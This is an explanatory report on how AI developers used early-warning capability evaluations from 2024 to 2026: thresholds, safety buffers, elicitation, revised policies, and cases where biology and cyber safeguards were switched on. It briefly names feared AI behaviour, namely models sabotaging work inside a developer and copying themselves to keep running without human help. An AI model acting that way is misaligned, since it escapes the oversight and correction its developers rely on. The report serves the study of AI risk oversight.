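# Can Early-Warning Tests Give Notice of the Highest AI Capability Tiers? The Record from 2024 to 2026

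## What is an early-warning evaluation?

An early-warning evaluation is a test that AI developers run on a model to find out whether it is getting close to a dangerous ability, while there is still time to prepare. The models are mostly large language models, which are general-purpose systems that learn from large amounts of text. The abilities that worry developers include helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, and carrying out AI research with little human help. These abilities can appear quickly from one model to the next, while protections against misuse and theft can take a long time to build.

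Since 2023 the largest developers have tied these tests to written policies. Each policy sets a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which stricter safeguards must be in place, and the developer tests new models for signs that they are approaching it. Between 2024 and 2026 the tests gave partial notice, in biology and cyber, of the first thresholds that called for special safeguards. It is less clear that the same method works for higher thresholds. That depends largely on how developers build the tests and what a model's passing or failing them can prove.

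### The if-then commitment

Under these policies, if a model has ability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it is not ready. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the example that if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. Karnofsky worked on the idea from its beginnings and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, so his is an insider's account, though it is frank about the approach's limits.

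The condition lets people who disagree about AI risk accept the same rule. Those who expect the dangerous ability next year can expect safeguards then, and those who think it will never arrive have agreed to little more than the cost of testing.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first large developer to adopt such a policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The policy placed Anthropic's models of the time at ASL-2 and described ASL-3, the next level of risk, in some detail. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and likened the exercise to building an aeroplane while flying it.

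OpenAI came next, with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023. A later revision, explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, reduced its scale to two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by September 2024, when Karnofsky compared the three companies' commitments. He found that Anthropic and OpenAI had tied particular safeguards to particular capability levels, while Google DeepMind planned to choose safeguards case by case. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks for their own rules, as GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

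### One warning cycle, step by step

A developer begins with a *threat model*, an account of who might do what harm and what stops them today. Karnofsky's example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Some of these weapons need only a modest budget and materials that are not especially hard to get, but most people lack the expertise to make them, and few of those who have it want to. A model that advised as well as a human expert would remove this barrier for anyone with access to it.

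An AI skill can be impressive without making harm easier to cause. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pictures each harm as lying behind a gate at some height, which an actor climbs towards on a ladder whose rungs are resources such as money, materials and expertise. AI adds danger where it supplies a missing rung. A model that can explain uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so it brings a novice hardly any closer to a nuclear weapon, but a state with a nuclear industry might gain a good deal from it.

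From the threat model the developer derives the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version that replaced the beta, has this order: a threat model for each area of risk, then thresholds that the company can measure. In Karnofsky's worked example a model reaches the threshold when it can advise a malicious person so well that this person has a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. (The companies word their own thresholds differently and have often reworded them.)

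Nobody can test for this directly. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each group succeeded in making and releasing the weapon. Researchers can approximate this with harmless substitutes, such as laboratory work on a pathogen that does not spread between people, but such trials are expensive and slow. Most testing therefore relies on *precursor tasks*, easier tasks that a model should master before it has the dangerous ability. A model that could stand in for an expert virology adviser should at least be able to answer an expert's questions about virology, or to spot what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. One way to find good questions is to have human experts advise novices over chat, see which steps are hardest, and turn the transcripts into tests. The industry's own overview, the Frontier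 Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, calls these tests bottleneck assessments, because each checks whether a model can clear one obstacle on the way to harm.

The next part is the *trigger score*, the result that counts as a warning. Developers often set it at the performance of human experts on the same tasks. They usually run the simpler tests first. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, allowed for a simple multiple-choice test, followed by more thorough testing only if the model did well.

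The developer sets the trigger below the threshold, and the distance between them is the *safety buffer*. Developers train models in large steps and test them only at intervals, so without a buffer a model could be short of the threshold at one test and past it at the next. Anthropic's first policy, for example, measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the amount of computation that training would have taken without improvements in method. It promised a test after every fourfold increase, and another every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training on selected material). It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test could have at most four times the effective compute at the next, still short of the threshold by a factor of one and a half. This reasoning holds only if the trigger really is that far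 below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques.

A low score means little unless testers have drawn out the model's best performance, a process called *elicitation*. It includes trying different prompts, giving the model tools, taking the best of several attempts, and fine-tuning the model for the task. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like ignorance, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping test versions that refuse less. Testers are trying to estimate what a determined adversary could extract, including a thief who had copied the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3 counted an ability as present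 if extra work costing less than 1 per cent of the training budget would bring it out. A year later the company conceded that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. Outsiders also keep finding better methods after a release, so the Forum suggests allowing for future improvement or giving test results an expiry date.

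When a model reaches the trigger score, the developer has a warning but must still make a *determination*, the formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, if the safeguards for the next level were ready when a warning came, the company would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

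The safeguards at the end of the cycle have to protect against misuse by users and theft of the model's weights. A developer can limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and hiring experts to try to get round these defences. It also needs strong security for the weights, since anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

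Practice has since moved away from this sequence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the thresholds but says the company cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed them. Instead of fixed tests, it recommends that developers make a strong overall argument for safety.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Suppose the only available test of whether someone can swim the English Channel is one length of a swimming pool. Failing is *rule-out evidence*, because it shows that the person is below the threshold for swimming the Channel. Passing easily does not settle the question, since millions of people who could not swim the Channel can swim a length. *Rule-in evidence*, which would show that the person is above the threshold, would have to come from a test much closer to the Channel swim itself.

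A precursor test works in the same way, and failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. In an invented example, testers start from a 10 per cent chance that a model has the dangerous ability. A model that has it passes the precursor test 98 times in 100, and a model that lacks it still passes 60 times in 100, because the test is easier than the dangerous task itself. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 0.6 per cent. If it passes, the chance rises to only about 15 per cent.

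Poor elicitation can make a failed test almost uninformative. If a dangerous model therefore passes only 70 times in 100, with the other figures unchanged, a failure still leaves the chance of danger at nearly 8 per cent. In practice, testers do not know these rates. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous ability. A pass can also mislead, since a model may have memorised similar problems from its training data.

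Passing a harder test would be stronger rule-in evidence, but it would also tend to leave little notice, because a model that can pass a test very close to the dangerous ability is itself very close to having it.

In practice, then, a pass mostly takes away a reason for confidence that the risk is low. The Frontier Model Forum describes two sensible responses, which are to put safeguards in place as a precaution or to run more realistic and expensive trials. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reported that the company's models now passed most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that it was high. It called this the "zone of ambiguity". OpenAI used similar wording about cyberattacks on 7 August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced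 that the company could not "rule out" abilities at its Critical level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Read literally, this means that OpenAI lacked the evidence to rule out the Critical level, and it leaves open whether Astra had reached it.

Crossing an early-warning threshold also doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to non-public data when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it while the risk is still low.

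### Two assumptions

Early-warning evaluations rest on the assumption that AI models acquire easier abilities before harder ones. If models acquire abilities in a different order from people, a model could fail a precursor test and still be dangerous, and its developer would have no warning. The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways this could happen. Experts may pick the wrong bottleneck to test, since a model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats might help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker might combine a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, even if neither would be enough alone. A new ability that is useful in a laboratory might matter even in a model with mediocre scores on general tests. The assumption is safest when the precursor is part of the dangerous ability, as answering questions about a procedure is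 part of advising on it. It is less reliable when the precursor only resembles the dangerous task and is easier for people.

It also assumes that enough time passes between the precursor and the threshold for the developer to finish its safeguards. Anthropic originally measured its buffer in compute, but safeguards take weeks or months of work, so the same buffer gives less notice the faster a developer scales up. A sudden jump in ability could use up the whole buffer between two tests. In 2024 Anthropic considered this risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might later need numerical predictions.

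In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if the gap between a warning and the dangerous capability proved too short, it would stop training until its safeguards caught up. The versions in force since February 2026 separate what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic can still pause, but it no longer promises to do so unconditionally, so warnings have to come early enough to leave time to prepare safeguards.

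## What are the higher tiers, and how have their definitions changed?

The higher tiers are the thresholds above the first one at which a developer switched on special safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own. All three cover biological weapons and automated AI research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks. The companies differ on where to set the thresholds and on what a developer should do after crossing one.

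The companies also keep revising their thresholds. Anthropic replaced its whole policy on 24 February 2026 and had amended the new one four times by 8 July. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework dated between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, but since August 2026 the company has been rewriting the document that contains them.

### The wording in force

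OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines two levels. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, while a model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

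Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", each of which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. It has only one level for cyberattacks and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The CBRN level concerns help to actors with low to medium resources, so it is close to the lower tier at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's upper levels are therefore the two for AI research.

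Anthropic has four thresholds in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. One covers help with known types of chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and another covers AI systems that companies rely on so heavily that the systems could commit serious sabotage. The other two are higher tiers, and the table lists them with their counterparts at OpenAI and Google.

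| Threshold | Wording in force | What it calls for | Declared reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost; or Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubled pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, alignment assessments, stronger testing of safeguards, externally reviewed risk reports | Yes, 10 November 2026 |
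| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Models can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to new weapons with catastrophic potential | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response | No |
| OpenAI: Critical, cyber | With tools but no human help, a model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many hardened critical systems; or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard | Yes, 1 September 2026, for Astra |
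| OpenAI: Critical, biological and chemical | A model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, connected to equipment, it can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without people | The same halt, and work on public policy and pandemic preparedness | No |
| OpenAI: Critical, self-improvement | "a superhuman research-scientist agent"; or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | The same halt | No |
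| Google: AI research, acceleration level 1 | A model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | None recorded in the framework |
| Google: AI research, automation level 1 | A model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4; a safety case as above | None recorded in the framework |

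(A zero-day exploit is an attack through a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. The security levels come from RAND, an American research institute that grades the protection of model weights from 1 to 5. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.)

Tiers with similar labels can have different thresholds. Anthropic defines CB-2 by reference to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best international programmes. With only the AI models of 2023, such a team would still have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace that specialist at every stage from designing the agent to spreading it, and if the result could be at least as bad as COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level specifies no budget or team, and it also covers a model that can make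 an already regulated biological agent by itself, given laboratory equipment. Such a model could still fall short of CB-2, because the weapon would not be new.

The required responses also differ. OpenAI's rule is the strictest on paper, because it would stop development until it had worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. Google does not require a halt to development. It recommends its security levels to the whole field, but may use a lower one itself if, for instance, comparable models are already public with weaker protection. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security of roughly RAND's level 4 and controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model,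 but it does not commit itself to doing so.

### What became of ASL-4

For most of this history, people asked when Anthropic would reach ASL-4, a level the company had left largely undefined in 2023 and promised to define later.

Until October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" to describe both models and the protections around them. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) limited the term to a set of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to show when a model needed the next set. The revision also introduced the company's first threshold for AI research.

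In March 2025 Anthropic named what might lie above ASL-3. One new threshold, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The company also split its AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 meant the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the threshold above it meant a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and of the efficiency with which developers use it. Despite its number, AI R&D-4 called for the ASL-3 security standard, because Anthropic reasoned that the danger at that stage came mostly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company and had little to do with stolen weights.

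In the March 2025 revision, Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level, including ASL-4, by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had already promised to do for all its stronger models. Two weeks later, Anthropic restructured the scheme in version 3.0. It now uses ASLs only for protections it already has in place. For future models it relies on arguments for safety, which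 must cover stated kinds of attacker, because it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid".

ASL-4 therefore disappeared without any model having reached it. CB-2 is recognisably the successor to CBRN-4, but Anthropic changed it substantially. It replaced state programmes with any well-resourced team, dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, and made the test whether a model can replace a rare specialist. Anthropic revised this wording again in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The entry-level researcher standard in AI R&D-4 has no direct successor among the current thresholds, although the threshold for sabotage by heavily used AI systems covers much of the risk that Anthropic had associated with it.

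### Two routes to the AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research nominally covers any field where very fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now the company assesses only AI research, which suits the strengths of current models and is easier to measure. A developer that speeds up AI research would also reach the other dangerous abilities sooner.

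One way for a model to reach the threshold is to be able to do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. A model either has this ability or lacks it, so testers could in principle look for it in a single model before release.

The other route is a doubled pace of progress, by which Anthropic means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In its example, a baseline year triples both the computing power used in training and algorithmic efficiency, the amount of progress that each unit of computing power yields. Together these multiply effective scale by 9 in one year and, because the gains compound, by 9 × 9 = 81 in two. A doubled pace would therefore bring an 81-fold gain within a year, rather than the 18-fold gain that comes from doubling 9.

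Doubling staff productivity would achieve much less. Suppose AI tools helped Anthropic's researchers make two years of algorithmic progress in one, a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one, while computing power still grew threefold. Effective scale would then grow 27-fold, as much as it would in a year and a half at the baseline pace, so the pace would have risen by half. For effective scale to grow 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, the researchers would need to make three years of algorithmic progress in one. The assumption that doubling productivity doubles algorithmic progress is also generous, because researchers who work twice as fast still need computing power for their experiments, and Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress.

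The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

These conditions leave a lot to Anthropic's judgement. A fast year can raise the baseline if Anthropic decides that it owed little to AI and the pace lasts for three generations, but the same year counts towards the threshold if Anthropic decides that AI was responsible. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, but also thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

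The words "observe or expect" are the most important for early warning, since they let Anthropic meet the condition before the doubling happens. A declaration based on expectation can therefore serve as a warning. Zinner explains that expectation matters because measures such as benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind the new models is finished, so a company that waited for them would make its safety decisions too late.

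Anthropic used this route on 10 November 2026. In an amended prospectus filed with the US securities regulator, it declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the pace of progress depends on a company's whole line of models, so a test of one model could not settle whether that pace meets the threshold.

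But outsiders can hardly check the claim. Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models during its review, but Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing them. Outsiders cannot recheck an unpublished forecast the way they can rerun a test to check its score.

OpenAI and Google both have to choose between evidence that comes early and evidence that can be checked. OpenAI has two criteria for Critical self-improvement, and it labels the superhuman research agent a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up a lagging one. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the lagging criterion applies far too late. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress could build up before a speed-up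 counted as sustained, and OpenAI has not defined "several months" or what makes an improvement "generational". The estimate depends on the length of "several months". At five times the 2024 pace, three years of progress takes about seven months. If three months counted as several, fifteen months of progress would build up, which is still a lot to discover afterwards.

The critique also contrasts OpenAI's fivefold criterion with Anthropic's twofold one. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because OpenAI measures against its progress in 2024 and Anthropic against a baseline that can rise. If progress without AI had sped up by half since 2024, OpenAI's criterion would be a little over three times the current baseline.

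Google's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so taken literally, it is reached only after the speed-up has happened. Any advance notice has to come from the alert thresholds that Google sets below its critical levels. For AI research, Google may also rely on its own records of how much its models speed up the work. It does not expect any outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so the usual allowance for determined adversaries matters less.

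### Does a warning mean much if the threshold moves?

A developer that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it can always report that they are still below it. The record gives some grounds for suspecting that this has happened.

Autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help, is the oldest case. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, this ability triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company demoted it to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that this level of ability justified ASL-3. In April 2025 OpenAI likewise moved autonomous replication from its tracked categories to a list of topics for further research. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had also set a Critical level for persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on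 a belief. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the 2025 version, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found that reasoning unpersuasive, arguing that OpenAI is still responsible for the risk even though society may have to deal with much of it.

The timing in 2026 looks worse. Anthropic retired AI R&D-4 two weeks after admitting that the threshold was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. In July it narrowed the AI research threshold after internal discussion of a hard case, in which overall progress is steady or even slowing but would be far slower without AI. The July wording excludes this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and the pace might simply continue. The reasoning is coherent, though a company in that position would already depend heavily on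 AI for its research.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold. The same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI says the framework, mostly written in 2023, no longer fits the systems the company builds.

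The companies can reply that the early wording was too vague to test, so there was no fixed threshold to move. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's AI research threshold described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean a doubled pace of progress or doubled productivity of researchers, which are far apart, as the arithmetic above shows. A warning based on that wording would have started an argument about what it meant. In April 2026 Anthropic settled on the doubled pace, which is harder to reach. It described the change as mostly a clarification of what it had always meant, but its changelog acknowledged that the new definition "involves some substantive changes". By July it had concluded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning difficult to turn into something measurable.

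The reply is convincing for the pace threshold, and later events support it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI used a rewrite to avoid declaring a threshold met. Anthropic declared the pace threshold met four months after narrowing it, so if it had reworded the threshold to avoid meeting it, the effort failed. OpenAI was still rewriting its framework when it declared in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, that its model had reached the Critical cyber level.

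It is a much weaker justification for dropping AI R&D-4. "Entry-level researcher" is also a vague term, but Anthropic could have sharpened it. As a lower step toward full automation, the threshold could have given notice of the one above it. Anthropic seems to see this gap, since it suggests in its current policy that earlier, easier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. The other two companies have kept or added such steps. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI treats this level as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security measures for Critical. Google has an acceleration level below full automation. In April 2026, it also added "tracked capability levels" for lesser risks, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains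 in an update to its announcement of the third version.

Google can also move the alert without changing the threshold. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may reset the alert to keep an appropriate safety buffer. This is reasonable if the first alert was too cautious, but dangerous if the judgement is wrong, because the company would then use up its buffer while believing it had restored it.

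Publishing every change helps outsiders catch abuse. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences, which is how anyone can know that the AI research threshold changed in April and July. But a changelog shows only that the threshold changed, so to keep a warning meaningful across a change, a developer would also have to judge its next model against the old wording.

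### Common thresholds and outside judges

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds that capability thresholds are a common feature. Each company still sets its own thresholds, as the difference between a twofold and a fivefold speed-up shows. If companies shared thresholds, no single developer could quietly change its own.

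In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a common scheme for AI developers, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. They would also limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit as safety methods improve. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI has found harder as models improve.

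The proposed measure combines perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it does not run out of range as a test with a maximum score does. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports serious weaknesses, some of which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes. Values are hard to compare between laboratories, and the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot verify. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

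Another drawback of using perplexity to warn of the higher tiers is that it measures general ability, so someone would still have to work out which value corresponds to a new biological weapon or an automated research laboratory. With a shared perplexity threshold, every developer might stop and check at the same point, but they would still need tests for particular dangers.

The other remedy is for outsiders to decide whether a company has met its own standards. The May 2026 critique of OpenAI objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no external evaluators. Anthropic argues that third parties should eventually determine which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, through regulation or, sooner, through voluntary auditors. Under Anthropic's own policy, if a risk report covering a model that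 has crossed the AI research threshold is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions, the company must already give at least one independent reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for a public verdict. The wording of the threshold therefore determines when this duty begins, which gives outsiders another reason to watch for changes to it.

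## What did early warnings achieve for biology and cyber at the lower tier?

Between May 2025 and February 2026, developers switched on special safeguards three times because a new model might have reached the first threshold that required them. Anthropic did so once, for weapons, and OpenAI did so twice, once for biology and once for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has recorded a cyber alert, which is one step short of its threshold.

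| Date | Model and step | What the tests showed | Decision | Did a warning come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic could not yet say whether the model needed ASL-3, but ruled out a need for anything stricter | Precaution | Yes. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic thought its next models might need ASL-3 |
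| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry | Small gains over earlier models, with scores above expert baselines on some tests and below them on others | Precaution, without "definitive evidence" | Yes. OpenAI already regarded its previous models as on the cusp |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: OpenAI's High level in cyber | The first model to pass the trigger scores on all three main tests | "Cannot rule out" | Yes. On 18 November 2025 OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold soon |
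| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Google's alert threshold in cyber | The model reached the alert but not the critical capability level | Below the threshold | The alert is the warning |

The warnings partly worked. Before each of the three decisions to add safeguards, the developer had expected a model to reach the threshold, and it had protections ready when it released the model. But in all three cases, the developer could not tell from its tests whether the model had crossed the threshold.

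### Biology: safeguards without proof

Anthropic's rules at the time required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards, and that it might remove them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

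Anthropic began preparing the ASL-3 safeguards one model earlier, with Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model did not need them, but Anthropic expected the risk to grow with its next releases, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It used the time to build filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related material, and more than 100 security controls. One of these limits how fast data can leave its systems, so that stealing a file as large as a model's weights would take a long time. Anthropic still treated its models differently when it released Opus 4, launching the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under only the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

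OpenAI published much more about the tests behind its decision on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code. The results are in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety testing. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

The test scores alone could not have triggered the decision, because ChatGPT agent was on the same side of every human baseline as its predecessors on all three tests. On questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, every model tested scored above a strong PhD-level expert (63 per cent) and below the experts' consensus answers (80 per cent). On a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent scored highest among the models, but they all scored below the median expert (42 per cent). On virology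 troubleshooting, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, and even GPT-4o beat the average human score.

OpenAI reasoned that a series of small gains, none alarming alone, could add up to crossing the threshold. It also drew on outside testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills and that the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

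NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision and argued in *Risky Business* that other developers should copy OpenAI's willingness to act without definitive evidence. The precaution has a drawback for legitimate users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's main monitor caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous biology content, but roughly a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous material. The High rating soon became routine, and OpenAI applied it to the main reasoning model in GPT-5 and later to its coding models.

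### Cyber: eleven weeks' notice

The clearest warning in the lower-tier record came in cyber. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published on 18 November 2025, OpenAI judged its new coding model to be below High but expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommended harder cyber tests and faster work on safeguards. Seventy-nine days later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

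To build its tests, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills. The attackers had to discover serious software flaws, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI matched each skill to a test:

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, test the discovery and use of flaws.
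- Cyber Range, a set of emulated computer networks, tests whole attacks.
- CVE-Bench, which contains real flaws in web applications, tests consistency.

OpenAI set what it calls a canary threshold on each test. As with other precursor tests, passing all three does not prove that a model has High capability. The Cyber Range networks, for example, lack the active defenders and much of the clutter of a real network.

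OpenAI already described the model released before GPT-5.3-Codex as "very capable" in cyber, but that model fell short on consistency. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex passed every canary threshold. It solved 12 of 15 Cyber Range scenarios, up from 8, and worked out unaided how to attack a modified program that earlier models could exploit only with hints.

The evidence on consistency was weaker. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the rise in score from 87 to 90 per cent was a gain of about three successes in 102 attempts. The improvement on Cyber Range was larger, but it is little evidence of consistency because OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

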